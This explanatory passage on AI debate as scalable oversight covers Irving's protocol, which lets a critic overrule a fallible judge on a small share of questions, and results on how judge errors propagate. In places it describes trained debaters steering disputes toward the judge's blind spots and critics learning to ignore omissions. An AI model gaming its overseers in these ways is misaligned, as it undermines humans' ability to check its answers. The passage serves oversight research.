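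A validator also misses some faults, because it rewards critics only for those it can test. A biography that leaves out a conviction for fraud can mislead even if every fact in it would pass the check. The critic would then learn to look for wrong dates and ignore omissions. For many questions where developers hope to use debate, such as whether a research plan is sound, nobody has a reliable validator.

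### Letting the critic overrule the judge

It may also be possible to live with a judge that has blind spots. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong about a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it, as a proposer and critic do. Before they debate, Bob chooses a rule $R$ that picks out certain questions. If one of them comes up, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The rule may pick out only a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions:

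$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[R(x)=1]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is some agreed distribution of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any $\varepsilon$ of the questions.

An invented example shows how this lets a correct refutation win. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 2%, that the judge is always wrong about whether a proof has missed a case, and that such questions make up 1% of the total. Alice offers a false proof that misses one case. Bob points this out, but the judge rules that nothing is missing. Bob has picked out questions about missed cases, so he changes the ruling and wins. He can correct all of the judge's errors if they fit within $\varepsilon$ and he knows where they are.

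Bob can use the same power against the truth. Suppose Alice's correct proof depends on the judge's correct ruling about whether some number is prime. If questions about primes make up 1% of the total, Bob can pick them out instead and reverse the ruling, so Alice loses. She can protect herself by giving more than one argument. If she has three independent proofs, each depending on a different 1% of questions, Bob can block only two of them. Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol may reject a true conclusion that rests on a single chain of argument. It also doesn't help when the judge wrongly rejects a true claim, because Alice has no matching right to overrule the judge.

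Bob's rule could be far too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob after he has seen the debate question and asking the copy which judge rulings it would reject. The copy starts afresh each time it is asked, so it can't adjust its answers as the debate goes on. Sampling questions from $\mu$ shows whether it rejects too many rulings. However, Bob may need to work out a great deal before the debate begins.

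### Which questions count toward ε

Irving points out that $\mu$ could be the distribution of questions people normally face or the one that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The two can be very different. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, $\varepsilon$ is also 1%, and the debaters learn to steer disputes so that 60% of the questions reaching the judge are of the type it gets wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is a share of ordinary questions, Bob may overrule the judge on all of that 60%, and Alice will struggle to win with anything. If it is a share of the questions in the debates, he may overrule the judge on only 1% of them, and most of the judge's errors go uncorrected.

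There is some reason to expect debate training to cause such a shift. In Wang's experiment, the strongest judge was wrong about far more of the answers it saw after training than before, and Bowkis and colleagues expect optimization to concentrate errors where reviewers miss them. Developers can at least observe the questions that trained debaters ask, but they may not know the ordinary distribution of questions. In both cases, Irving says, it remains an assumption that the judge errs on at most $\varepsilon$ of the questions.

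In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could ever verify $\varepsilon$, since many questions of interest have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that in some cases a team with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers. Comparing these with the judge's would give some information about $\varepsilon$ if developers know $\mu$, but it would not detect errors that the experts share with the judge. Irving also suggested raising $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on its task and then lowering it a little, which he described as not "amazing". This finds the largest $\varepsilon$ at which the system still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

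Wei Dai also gave an example in which Bob seems bound to win. The question is whether some computer program ever stops, the judge is an oracle that always knows, and $\mu$ treats all programs equally. The programs relevant to the question are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule every useful answer, and Alice wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. The example requires Bob to choose his rule after seeing the question, and Wei Dai asked whether he does. He does in the version with a saved copy. Irving's reply did not address this example. Another commenter objected that a single error rate is too simple for people, who make more mistakes when they are tired or being manipulated.

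In separate comments, Irving describes debate as a shortcut for a much larger computation that would consult human judgment on every branch of an argument. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give a wrong answer, and even perfect debate training would only reach that answer faster. A protocol that tolerates some errors could partly address this problem.

Even a judge that rarely errs may cause a learner to make more mistakes than the judge does. In one family of problems that Lechner and colleagues construct, the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes in total when the judge is perfect. If the judge gives $k$ wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d\times k$. With $d=10$, each wrong verdict can therefore cause several mistakes, and the learner's error rate may never fall to the judge's. When a learner trains on labeled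 examples instead, its error rate does approach the share of wrong labels. The results differ because a debater never sees the right answer, only whether a particular argument won. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, and Lechner and colleagues don't estimate how often real training would resemble them.
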